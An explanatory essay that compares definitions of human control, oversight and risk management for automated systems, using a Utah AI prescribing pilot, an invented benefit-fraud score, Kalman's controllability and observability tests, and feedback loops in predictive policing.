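# What human control and oversight of technology mean beyond risk management

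## What do control, oversight and risk management mean?

Laws, ethics codes and technical standards demand human control and human oversight from the people who build or use automated systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, use similar language. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that such texts conflate control and oversight, partly because neither word has a settled meaning. Engineers and company lawyers had given the words different meanings long before AI policy adopted them.

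### Control and oversight before AI

In engineering, control can work without a person. *Overview of the Field*, a survey chapter on control engineering, defines it as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. A controller senses what a system is doing, compares that with the desired behaviour, computes a correction and applies it. The usual example is a thermostat. Someone sets a temperature, the device measures the room, and the difference switches the heating on or off. Heat takes time to arrive and the sensor lags, so a good thermostat switches the heating off shortly before the room reaches the target; otherwise the temperature swings back and forth. So whoever designs a controller has to know how the system will respond.

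Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, because the result feeds back into the next action. An open loop follows a plan without checking the result, like heating that runs from six to eight every morning whatever the weather. Closed-loop control needs a goal, a measurement and a correction. If a thermostat's sensor breaks, the heating may keep running, but the thermostat no longer controls the temperature.

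Writers on management define control in terms of power. Edward Herman, an economist who studied who runs large corporations, defined it in 1981 as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", either directly or by influencing those who decide. He separated "literal control", the power to make a company's key decisions about products, markets, investment and senior staff, from the "power to constrain", such as a veto over an appointment. Because Herman defined control as a capacity, an owner who could dismiss the management has it even in years when the owner does nothing. Oversight is less direct, and Kanda defined it in 2000 as "overseeing or monitoring others' activities and not doing things directly".

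Both definitions appear in a study of company boards, *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (Cullen and Brennan, 2017), which collected eleven definitions of these terms from earlier research. Some of the definitions used the terms interchangeably. One defined control partly as a right to monitor, Kanda's explained oversight as monitoring, and under another, an overseeing board must also control major pay decisions.

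Cullen and Brennan came to the problem through 25 interviews and a focus group with directors of investment funds in Ireland. These funds have an odd structure. Each has a board with legal duties but typically no employees, and the financial firm that launched the fund designs it, chooses the directors and makes the main decisions. None of the directors described their own role as control. One said of the board's role, "It's oversight; it cannot be control." From this the two authors built a grid, which sorts roles by how closely someone can observe and whether they can act themselves:

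| | No direct action | Direct action |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct observation** | Monitoring | Control |
| **Indirect observation** | Oversight | Shareholder activism |

Oversight is the weakest position in the grid, because those who hold it can get something changed only through another party. Cullen and Brennan concede that their categories are idealised and that people don't always keep to them in practice. One director used "oversee" and "monitor" for the same task in consecutive sentences. Their evidence also comes only from directors in one industry and one country. But bodies outside investment funds also carry legal responsibility without much power, and Cullen and Brennan expect the same pattern on the boards of subsidiaries and state-owned companies.

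For technology, control can be defined as the capacity to start, limit, steer or stop what a system does, before or while it acts, which keeps Herman's idea of capacity. Oversight can be defined as watching over and reviewing a system, or the people who run it, with some power to have it corrected. This gives oversight slightly more force than Cullen and Brennan do. Not everyone accepts this division. Manheim and Homewood, for example, distinguish the two by timing and by level of organisation.

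### Risk management

Risk management means identifying possible harms, estimating their likelihood and severity, reducing them and accepting the risk that remains. The standard reference is the International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines better known as ISO 31000.

1. The organisation sets the scope and context of the exercise, and the criteria by which it will judge a risk acceptable or not.
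2. It assesses the risks. It identifies what could happen, analyses how likely and how serious that would be, and evaluates the result against its criteria.
3. It treats the risks that fail the criteria, by choosing measures and carrying them out. It may give up the activity, make the harm rarer or milder, or knowingly keep the risk.
4. It monitors and reviews whether the measures work, and records and reports what it finds.

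Throughout this process, organisations communicate with the people concerned and consult them. ISO's guidelines are for organisations of any size or sector. They are guidance only, and organisations cannot be certified for following them. A revision was at the committee-draft stage in March 2026.

Risk managers use the word "control" in their own sense, which causes a good deal of confusion. In ISO's vocabulary, a control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a lock, a second signature or a person who checks a computer's output. An organisation can therefore list "human control" among its safeguards when all it has is a reviewer at the end of the process, who may have nothing like the capacity Herman described.

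### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The most familiar vocabulary for human involvement in AI comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an independent panel, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, wrote at the Commission's request. Under the heading of human agency and oversight, which the group derived from a principle of respect for human autonomy, the guidelines name three approaches:

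- **Human in the loop** is the capability for a person to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human on the loop** is the capability for a person to intervene while the system is being designed and to monitor it in operation.
- **Human in command** is the capability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it.

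Later writers use these terms differently. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, calls all three "human control". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes human in the loop as embedding human oversight directly in AI decision-making, a definition that covers most of the field. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary on the AI Act from In Principle, narrows human in command to supervision of a system's aggregate behaviour. For example, if software decides on pay rises, the people in command check that the overall pattern stays within some agreed level of parity, without looking at individual employees.

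Baum and Laux (2026) make the most developed objection in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They point out that computer scientists apply "human in the loop" both to someone who labels training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, though the two affect the outcome in quite different ways. Baum and Laux propose asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway but the person could have changed or stopped it, the person is on the loop. For example, a person is in the loop if a computer may act only after they approve, and on the loop if it will act in a minute unless they object.

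This departs from the 2019 guidelines, which count a person as "in the loop" if they are able to intervene in each decision. The causal version is better for most purposes because an outsider can check whether it applies. "Human in command" remains a useful term for people who decide whether, when and how anyone uses the system.

### Data-driven infrastructure

These terms are easiest to apply to one machine with one operator, but many of the systems that matter most to people are shared, like roads or water pipes. A data-driven infrastructure is a shared system that many services or people depend on and that behaves largely according to collected data.

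A company computes a credit score from records of past borrowing and repayment, and many lenders then consult it. The person who turns down a loan application usually had no part in producing the score, so it can be unclear who made the decision. Baum and Laux note that, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself amount to an automated decision.

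A public agency uses a benefit-fraud score to rank claims by how closely they resemble past cases of fraud. The agency may be the score's only user, but claimants also depend on the score because they cannot take their claims elsewhere.

A power grid works most like the thermostat. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so automatic controllers measure the grid's frequency and raise or lower the output of power stations to keep that frequency steady. *Overview of the Field* lists power generation and distribution among the industries that control systems made possible. A grid is data-driven to the extent that forecasts of demand and weather, rather than fixed schedules, determine which plants run.

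The grid has a numerical goal, almost immediate measurement and correction within seconds. The two scores do not come with a feedback loop like this. For example, a lender that refuses an applicant does not find out whether that applicant would have repaid.

### An invented example: the fraud score

In this invented example, an agency handles 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A computer scores every claim and flags 5,000 as suspicious, of which 600 are fraudulent. A caseworker reviews each flagged claim.

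| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| **Not fraudulent** | 4,400 | 94,600 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The score is informative, since 12% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 1% of all claims. It also finds 60% of the fraud while flagging only 5% of the claims. Yet 88% of the flags fall on people who have committed no fraud, because honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones by 99 to 1. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The score classifies 95,200 claims correctly, or 95.2%, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time while catching no fraud.

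A perfect caseworker would clear all 4,400 wrongly flagged claimants and confirm the 600 frauds, while one who agreed with every flag would leave the 4,400 under suspicion and perhaps without money. Neither would find the other 400 frauds, because caseworkers never see those claims.

If the agency stops a payment only after the caseworker confirms the flag, the caseworker is in the loop. If the flag stops the payment automatically and the caseworker can restore it, the caseworker is on the loop, and claimants wait without income when there is a backlog of files. No one is in or on the loop for the 95,000 unflagged claims. The managers are in command because they chose to use a score and decide how suspicious a claim must look before the computer flags it. In Herman's terms, the managers have literal control, and the caseworker has at most a power to constrain.

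If the agency bought the software, the supplier is also involved. Under the AI Act, the supplier is the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it, and the agency is the "deployer", which uses the system under its own authority. The provider may have decided much of what the caseworker sees on the screen long before the first claim came in.

### What oversight is for

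A caseworker or other human can have several roles in an automated system. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists, among others, correcting errors and bias, keeping the system resilient, justifying its decisions, protecting dignity and providing accountability. Four purposes matter most for laws and ethics codes on technology.

Oversight can serve to reduce risk. *In Principle* explains that Article 14 of the AI Act gives oversight the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. By that measure, the caseworker's value is the number of wrongful flags the review removes, minus any frauds it lets through.

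Human control may serve to ensure that someone can fairly be held morally responsible when, for example, a family wrongly loses its income. Koulu finds that legal scholars often defend human control for a practical reason, which is that liability law needs a human to hold responsible. Koulu also finds that many treat human participation as a condition of legitimate decisions, usually without explaining why at length.

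Human oversight may protect rights. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and lawyers commonly read it as requiring a person in the decision chain. On that reading, people affected by such decisions have a right to a human decision-maker even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

Human oversight may also serve legal conformity. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the legal requirements. Human oversight is one of those requirements, and the instructions that come with the system must describe the measures that make it possible.

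## How does control differ from oversight?

Many arrangements fall between the definitions of control and oversight. A doctor who must sign a software-written prescription before it takes effect can stop it, which sounds like control, but most people would also say the doctor oversees the software. Manheim and Homewood classify such cases by when people act and at what level of an organisation. Baum and Laux consider whether the system can go ahead without the person, while *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* focuses on how much the person's answers can change the result. A pilot project in Utah is a useful test of all three approaches because it moves doctors in stages from approving an AI system's decisions to checking a few of them afterwards.

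### The Utah pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to write first prescriptions for acne in Utah. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the safeguard as "three stages of physician review". Practising medicine in Utah ordinarily requires a licence, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a rule for one product if the profession's regulator agrees. It did so here for a year.

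Patients must be adults. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the app then produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription for something that goes on the skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's plan:

1. For the first 100 patients, over at least four weeks, two doctors independently review every prescription, and the patient gets nothing until both approve.
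2. For up to 500 patients, over at least eight weeks, the app issues prescriptions itself. A doctor looks at every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. From then on, a doctor reviews a tenth of the prescriptions each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or that the app passed to a human.

Before each step, the company needs written permission from the state, 95% agreement between the app and the doctors, and no serious adverse events. As long as doctors approve everything in advance, they may catch the app's worst mistakes, so an absence of serious harm is evidence about the app and the doctors together. The rate of agreement is better evidence about the app alone. The number of patients is also small, so even if none of 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

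The loosening of human review can be reversed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, stop the app from prescribing alone and return to having doctors review every case.

The office answers the question of whether AI prescribes "without human oversight" by describing the whole sequence as a form of oversight. A patient who reads only the word "oversight" can't tell whether two doctors approved the prescription or no doctor looked at it, which may happen with nine in ten prescriptions once sampling begins.

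### Time and level

Manheim and Homewood start from a grid that Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum drew up in 2021 for autonomous weapons. One side of the grid is time: before, during or after a system's use. The other has three layers. The technical layer is the machinery and software, the sociotechnical layer is people working with them, and the governance layer is the bodies that set policy and hold others to account. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for the technical and sociotechnical layers before and during use, and call the rest oversight. Filled in with examples from the Utah pilot, the grid looks like this:

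| | Before use | During use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Control: programmers restrict the app to a list of skin treatments | Control: the app blocks a patient under 18 | Oversight: outside auditors examine the app's decision logs |
| **Sociotechnical** | Control: the company sets up a procedure for passing difficult cases to doctors | Control: two doctors approve each prescription | Oversight: a doctor reviews the past week's prescriptions |
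| **Governance** | Oversight: outside clinicians assess the proposal | Oversight: the state decides whether the company may loosen review | Oversight: the state reads monthly reports and can end the pilot |

On this account the pilot passes from control to oversight at the moment when the app begins to issue prescriptions itself.

Manheim and Homewood then distinguish active oversight, in which people watch a system as it runs and step in or repair what goes wrong, from passive oversight, in which they are not continuously involved. Oversight can also be preventive, meant to find a failure before it does harm, or remedial, meant to put the harm right. Some passive oversight does neither, and only supplies information or incentives that may prevent the next failure.

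In their examples, anomaly detection, in which software alerts a person to unusual behaviour, is passive and preventive. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail before its release, is active and preventive. Correcting wrong decisions, appeals to a human and liability for damage are all remedial. A register of accidents and near misses does not repair damage, but it can stop a company from repeating a mistake and warn its competitors.

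Control and oversight also need different things to work. Control needs either limits set in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. A car's fuel injectors, for example, work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers have to set the limits beforehand. Oversight needs above all a way to detect failures, and after that a way to reverse them. Banks can often catch a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it. A doctor who reviews last week's prescriptions can tell a patient to stop using a cream, but can't undo a reaction that has already happened.

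As a rough measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: the share of cases someone checks, the share of failures in those cases that the person detects, and the share of detected failures that someone remedies. Suppose a Utah doctor notices 80% of faulty prescriptions, and the company corrects 90% of these before they do harm. A weekly review of every case would then correct 72% of faulty prescriptions (1 × 0.8 × 0.9). Reviewing a 10% sample would correct 7.2%, plus any revealed by side effects and complaints. Approval in advance does much better. If each of two doctors misses 20% of the faults, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. In practice they probably find the same cases difficult, so the true figure would be higher.

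Red-teaming is the weak point in the scheme. It is done before release, often by engineers working on the technical layer, so by time and level it should be control. But Manheim and Homewood reasonably class it as oversight, because red-teamers find faults and someone else has to fix them. They also accept that preventive oversight ultimately depends on control. Control and oversight are then separated by the difference between being able to prevent a fault and finding it, and time and level are only a guide to that distinction.

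### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux distinguish the roles by cause and effect rather than by level. No decision takes effect without the person in the loop. The person on the loop can change or stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead, or change the process itself. They also define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the process and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI.

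Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. A person is a gate if a decision cannot take effect without their approval. Prescriptions written by Nolla's app have no effect until doctors sign them, so the doctors are a gate even if they approve every one. A person on the loop who watches and lets a decision pass makes no causal difference to it, but Baum and Laux think the watching still has value because that person would have stopped a bad decision.

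People can be on the loop in three ways, which differ in timing. In the synchronous mode, a person can intervene before a decision takes effect. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews decisions later and can change only how the system behaves in future. The length of the delay doesn't matter. If Nolla held back all its prescriptions until a doctor had reviewed the week's batch, the review would be synchronous. Because Nolla sends them out first, its weekly review is asynchronous.

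In the anticipatory mode, people set limits on what the system may do and revise them based on what it does. In an older Utah pilot, for example, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The pilot's agreement originally allowed lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. It now requires 250 within each group of medicines, and two drugs have come off the permitted list. Baum and Laux count such limits as human involvement only because people can revise them, whereas a limit that nobody can change during the system's life is part of its design.

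A person's causal position does not show that they judge independently, so Baum and Laux ask separately whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the rest of a case could have done so. A hospital doctor may, after years of working with an early-warning system, have learned to judge danger by the system's criteria, and would then be poor at catching the dangers it misses. If the two Utah doctors both begin from the app's suggestion, neither is fully independent of the app, even though they work independently of each other.

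Baum and Laux's most contentious claim is that human oversight in the legal sense always means being on the loop. They argue that an official who clicks "approve" on every case is necessary to the process but may oversee nothing, while someone outside it with time, training and a working stop button may provide real protection. A person who has to act for the process to run is also part of what needs watching, which creates conflicts of interest and increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system suggests.

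The argument shows that a compulsory signature is not enough for oversight, but not that the person signing cannot also be overseeing. The Utah doctors seem to fit the definition of an overseer quite well, since they have the training, see every case and can prevent harm. To exclude them, Baum and Laux have to assume that oversight is by definition external to the chain of decisions. A lawmaker could reject that assumption, and Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the AI Act's own terms.

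Baum and Laux soften the claim by allowing one person to hold two roles. A doctor who refuses a single prescription acts as a gate, but the same doctor exercises oversight by noticing that the app keeps choosing too strong a cream and getting the company to suspend the app. Where one person has to do both jobs, Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern, and that the system show the person where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

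### How much a person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* borrows its categories from the theory of computation, where a "reduction" solves one problem using answers to another. Computer scientists imagine a program that can pause to question an outside helper, called an oracle, and then continue with the answer. They assume nothing about how the oracle works. In the paper, the oracle is a human, and the categories depend on how often the program needs one.

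Only "real" questions count, meaning those where different answers could lead to different results. An emergency stop is always possible, but it doesn't count as a result. This gives three kinds of arrangement, which the paper illustrates with software that plans a car journey:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the software never asks a real question. It proposes one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
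- **Endpoint action:** it asks exactly one, at the very end. It offers the fastest route, the most economical and so on, and the driver picks one.
- **Involved interaction:** it asks several, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver wants to visit a sibling, and the software asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may end by suggesting the train.

Let x be the case and f the person's judgement. With trivial monitoring, the program computes a result g(x), and the person can only let it through or stop it. With endpoint action, the program prepares a question h(x), and the result is the person's answer, f(h(x)). In an involved interaction, the program sends the person a first question, q₁ = h₁(x), and receives the answer a₁ = f(q₁). It then uses that answer to compute the next question, q₂ = h₂(x, a₁), and so on.

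The mathematics doesn't account for how much people can handle. A program that asks 20 fixed yes-or-no questions could instead list every possible combination of answers and let the person choose one. The two designs differ little in the theory, but the list would have 2²⁰, or about a million, entries.

The paper favors involved interaction because it gives people more chances to apply their own values and to notice a fault partway through. It argues that the law should require at least endpoint action where the stakes are high. This standard has a strange result in Utah. If the two doctors can only approve or refuse prescriptions, they are trivial monitors, the lowest category, even though they can keep any bad prescription from reaching a patient. If they can also replace one cream with another, they move up to endpoint action. Refusing is a good safeguard when the worst outcome is a longer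 wait for an acne cream, but it would be a much poorer one in a system that cannot safely stop.

The category of trivial monitoring is also hard to apply consistently. The paper includes an Uber test car in it, although the operator could take the wheel and so do more than stop the car.

According to the paper, more human involvement makes it harder to establish whose input led to a harm. When a doctor approves a finished prescription, anyone can see afterwards what the doctor contributed, but in a long exchange each answer changes the next question. The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable, although the mathematics doesn't quite prove that. The program in the model is deterministic, so an investigator with a full log can run it again with one answer changed. However, the investigator can't determine how the person would have answered the new questions that followed.

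Simple arrangements don't guarantee clear responsibility either. In Utah, every prescription is issued under a named doctor's licence, including the many that no doctor will read once doctors check only a sample.

### Signatures, tests and appeals

The three accounts agree on little when applied to the same cases:

| | Manheim and Homewood | Baum and Laux | *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* |
|---|---|---|---|
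| **Two doctors must approve each prescription** | Control | In the loop, and not oversight in itself | Trivial monitoring if they can only refuse, endpoint action if they can change it |
| **A doctor reviews it within a week** | Oversight | On the loop, asynchronous | No human involvement in that prescription |
| **Experts test the app before its release** | Oversight | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme |
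| **A patient appeals after the decision** | Oversight | On the loop, but in no clear mode | Outside the original computation |

Accounts of control and oversight disagree most sharply, and in substance, about cases where a person's signature is required. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a company executive, Pavelle, describes doctors as "in the loop" while "the AI is still doing all the work". Both can be true, because the doctors have complete power over whether a prescription goes out and perhaps none over what it contains.

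The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy confirms that the state's medical licensing board has raised concerns about how doctors and companies supervise the prescribing pilots. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce responded in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The doctors can stop a prescription before it takes effect, so their signature counts as control under Manheim and Homewood's definition. But the control is narrow, and anyone describing the pilot should mention whether the doctors can change a prescription or only block it.

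Testing before release is harder to classify. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, the company tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. Baum and Laux cover only systems in operation, so their scheme excludes most testing of this sort. The one exception is when a hospital buys a finished system and tests it before switching it on. The supplier's period of operation has already begun by then, so the hospital's tests fall within it.

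Manheim and Homewood count the tests as oversight, whoever performs them. It seems more useful to ask what the testers can do with their findings. Testers who can only write a report that managers may ignore have oversight at most. If the app cannot launch without their consent, they also have control, because they can stop it before it acts.

Baum and Laux's synchronous and asynchronous modes don't cover every appeal. If a decision is suspended until someone has heard the appeal, that person is on the loop in the synchronous mode. Often, though, the decision takes effect at once. For example, a welfare agency stops a payment, the claimant appeals, and weeks later an official restores the money. This is too late for the synchronous mode. The asynchronous mode doesn't fit either, because it covers changes to the system's future behaviour, and the official has only reversed one past decision.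 Manheim and Homewood's "remedial oversight" describes this case better.

In an appeal, unlike in other oversight, it is also the claimant who finds the error, so the official doesn't have to. This works well for someone whose income has stopped, but badly for patients who don't know that a different cream would have suited them better. Nolla's patients can message a doctor at any time, but they need a reason to think that something is wrong.

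### Where the system ends

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what people include in "the system". Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. If the system is the production line, the inspector is outside it and provides active, remedial oversight. If the system is the whole factory, the same inspector doing the same work is a human in the loop and part of its control. They regard the choice between these definitions as a management decision that matters because it can affect how a company runs the system.

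Baum and Laux describe the same problem with a self-driving car. A buyer would learn very little from hearing that the driver is "in the loop" of the car as a whole, because the driver's role varies by function. The car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which puts the driver in the loop. It may choose a new route by itself unless the driver objects, which puts the driver on the loop. It may also brake in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver then has only an anticipatory role, and only if the car lets the driver adjust how sensitive the brakes are.

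The Utah pilot changes category in the same way. The app produces its recommendations without any doctor, so if the system is the app, the two approving doctors are outside inspectors, but if it is the whole prescribing service, they are a gate within it. The weekly review comes too late to stop the prescription, but because patients use acne treatments for weeks, it can still stop most of the course of treatment. If the process is the whole pilot, with each week's findings changing how the app later behaves, then even *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* would have to recognise repeated human input where it had found none before.

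An organisation that can choose the boundary can therefore choose the label, and it has an interest in choosing the more reassuring one. A better rule is to start with the outcome that matters to the person affected, such as a prescription, a refused loan or a stopped payment, and include everything that must happen before it takes effect. For a loan, that usually means at least two organisations. There may be no human in the loop if the boundary includes only the credit agency's score, but extending it to the refusal brings in a loan officer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* interprets the SCHUFA judgment as a case where this officer looked only at the score, so what appeared to be an endpoint action was really trivial monitoring. An officer in that position can refuse to follow the score, but has no power over how the agency calculates it for every other lender.

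## Why are the effects of data-driven infrastructure hard to trace, and what does that do to control?

A credit agency can change its scoring method for every lender at once, yet it may never learn how the change affected people who were turned down or gave up applying. Controlling a system requires both the power to change it and some way to see how it has changed. Engineers treat these as separate conditions, and a system can meet one without the other.

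### Controllability and observability

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the conditions of controllability and observability around 1960. Liu and Barabási (2015) explain in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* that a system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone can work out its full state from its measured inputs and outputs. A system's state is the minimum information about its past needed to predict its future.

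Suppose the agency with the fraud score finds that honest people who hear about wrongful investigations stop claiming. Let x₁ be the number of open flags and x₂ the number of honest people who stay away, both counted as departures from their usual level, so that either can be negative. Each month half of the open flags close and the agency opens u new ones. Every five open flags deter one more honest person, and four fifths of the people already deterred stay away for another month:

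- x₁ next month = 0.5x₁ + u
- x₂ next month = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂

The agency counts its flags, so its only measurement is y = x₁. Nobody records the claims that people did not make.

Kalman's tests use three matrices of these numbers (a semicolon starts a new row). A = [0.5 0; 0.2 0.8] describes how the variables affect each other, B = [1; 0] describes where the agency can act, and C = [1 0] describes what it measures. With two variables, the system passes a test if that test's matrix has rank 2, meaning neither row is a multiple of the other.

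Since AB = [0.5; 0.2], the controllability matrix [B AB] is [1 0.5; 0 0.2]. It has rank 2, so the agency can reach any combination of flags and deterrence within two months. For example, it can bring 100 people back and return the number of flags to its starting level by opening 500 fewer flags than usual in the first month and 250 more than usual in the second.

**Observability.** The matrix is C with CA beneath it, or [1 0; 0.5 0]. The second row is half the first, so the rank is only 1 and the system fails. Two situations with very different amounts of deterrence produce identical records if the agency adds no flags beyond the usual number:

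| | Start | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open flags, in both situations** | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| **People deterred, situation 1** | 0 | 20 | 26 |
| **People deterred, situation 2** | 500 | 420 | 346 |

The agency can move the number of deterred people to any level it likes, but can't tell what that number is. If it knew the 0.2 and the 0.8, it could estimate the number, and any error in its starting guess would shrink by a fifth each month. But it can't learn those two figures from its flags. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. An analyst with years of the agency's data would find that the first equation fit perfectly, and would have no reason to suspect a second.

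Measuring deterrence alone would work much better. C would then be [0 1] and CA would be [0.2 0.8], and the matrix with these two rows has rank 2. The number of people staying away depends partly on the number of earlier flags, so the agency could infer the number of flags from measurements of how many people stay away.

The mathematics is only an analogy for a real benefits agency. According to Liu and Barabási, it requires an accurate map of which parts affect which, a description of how, and precise parameter values. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. Even for human cells, they report, the available maps cover less than a fifth of the possible interactions between proteins. Claimants are even harder to model because they change their behavior in response to what they learn.

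The rank test is also too strict, because it requires the ability to reach every state when an agency only needs to avoid the bad ones. At the same time, it can pass a system too easily because it doesn't account for noise. If deterred people make fewer claims, the number of flags should fall slightly, and including that small link in the equations would let the system pass. In practice, nobody could distinguish that fall from the effects of a good year for employment.

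Nonlinear systems, where effects are not proportional to causes, have no general test that is both necessary and sufficient for controllability. Liu and Barabási give the example of a variable that a controller can make rise faster or slower but can never lower. Some harms that follow a stopped payment are similar, because an agency can stop causing evictions but cannot reverse the ones that have happened.

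### What a power grid has that a score lacks

The effects of data-driven infrastructure are hard to trace, but engineers can measure the frequency of a power grid and set precise limits on it. Continental Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the EU's 2017 rules for grid operators set a standard range of 0.05 hertz either side. After a disturbance, the frequency should settle within 0.2 hertz of its target and return to normal within 15 minutes. The power stations that respond first must measure frequency to within 0.01 hertz and deliver their full reserve within 30 seconds. The rules allow the frequency to be outside the standard range for at most 15,000 minutes a year, or about 3% of the time.

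Operators of a European electricity grid know within seconds when its frequency departs from 50 hertz, although the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal showed that they can't observe everything on the grid. A benefits agency has no comparable measure for a fraud score. No rule sets how many honest people the score may deter from claiming, and the agency has no way to count them.

### The people nobody checked

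An agency usually learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates. In the invented example, the score missed 400 frauds. If the agency trains next year's score on its records, those 400 will appear as honest claims. If it uses the same records to evaluate this year's score, the score will seem to have caught every fraud, when it actually caught 60%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the "selective labels problem" in a 2017 paper with that title. Their main example is bail in the United States, where a court finds out whether a defendant would commit another crime only if a judge releases that defendant. They proposed using differences in leniency between judges. Researchers start with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose later conduct they know. They have the algorithm choose which of these to detain until it is as strict as a harsher judge, then compare the crime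 rates. The method depends on judges receiving similar cases and some judges being lenient enough.

An agency without lenient judges can check unflagged claims at random, but when fraud is rare, it takes many checks to get a useful estimate. Only 400 of the 95,000 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four. From four cases, the agency could conclude only that the total number of fraudulent unflagged claims was between about 100 and 970. Each check also takes staff time and subjects someone to an investigation without any particular reason to suspect them.

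### Patrols that produce their own evidence

The problem gets worse when the missing outcomes affect where people look next. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crime where they patrol, and what they find is added to the records that determine the next patrols.

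The model has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls, p, is the current estimate of A's share of all crime.

If λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit, the chance that the next new ball is red is:

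pλ_A / (pλ_A + (1 − p)λ_B)

When the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, the expression equals p. New evidence then confirms the mix already in the urn, and the estimate settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. When a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the expression is smaller than p. Red's share keeps falling, and in the long run every patrol goes to B, although nearly half should go to A.

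But the long run can be very long when the rates are close. With rates of 10% and 11%, and one ball of each colour at the start, the difference in crime alone would take billions of recorded crimes to give B nine times as many balls as A. Over any realistic period, early luck matters far more than this difference. The difference has a faster effect when the rates are further apart. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the patrols shared between the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, the top one should have received 56.7%, but the simulation ended up sending it all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

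The paper's remedy is for the software to discard more of the crimes discovered where police go more often. If police go to one neighbourhood 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. The chance that a ball enters the urn is then p(1 − p)λ_A for red and p(1 − p)λ_B for black, so new balls arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, this correction brought the predictions close to the right split on average, though they remained noisy.

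These are simulations rather than results from a police force, and the proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues accept that the remedy may fail if officers search one neighbourhood's residents more readily than another's. The remedy corrects for how often police visit a neighbourhood, but not for what they do there, which is unmeasured.

### Errors that surface late

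Some outcomes do become known, but only after a long delay. A mortgage lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and by then it has used the same scoring method for thousands of other loans. Like the thermostat with a slow sensor, the lender is then correcting for conditions that no longer exist.

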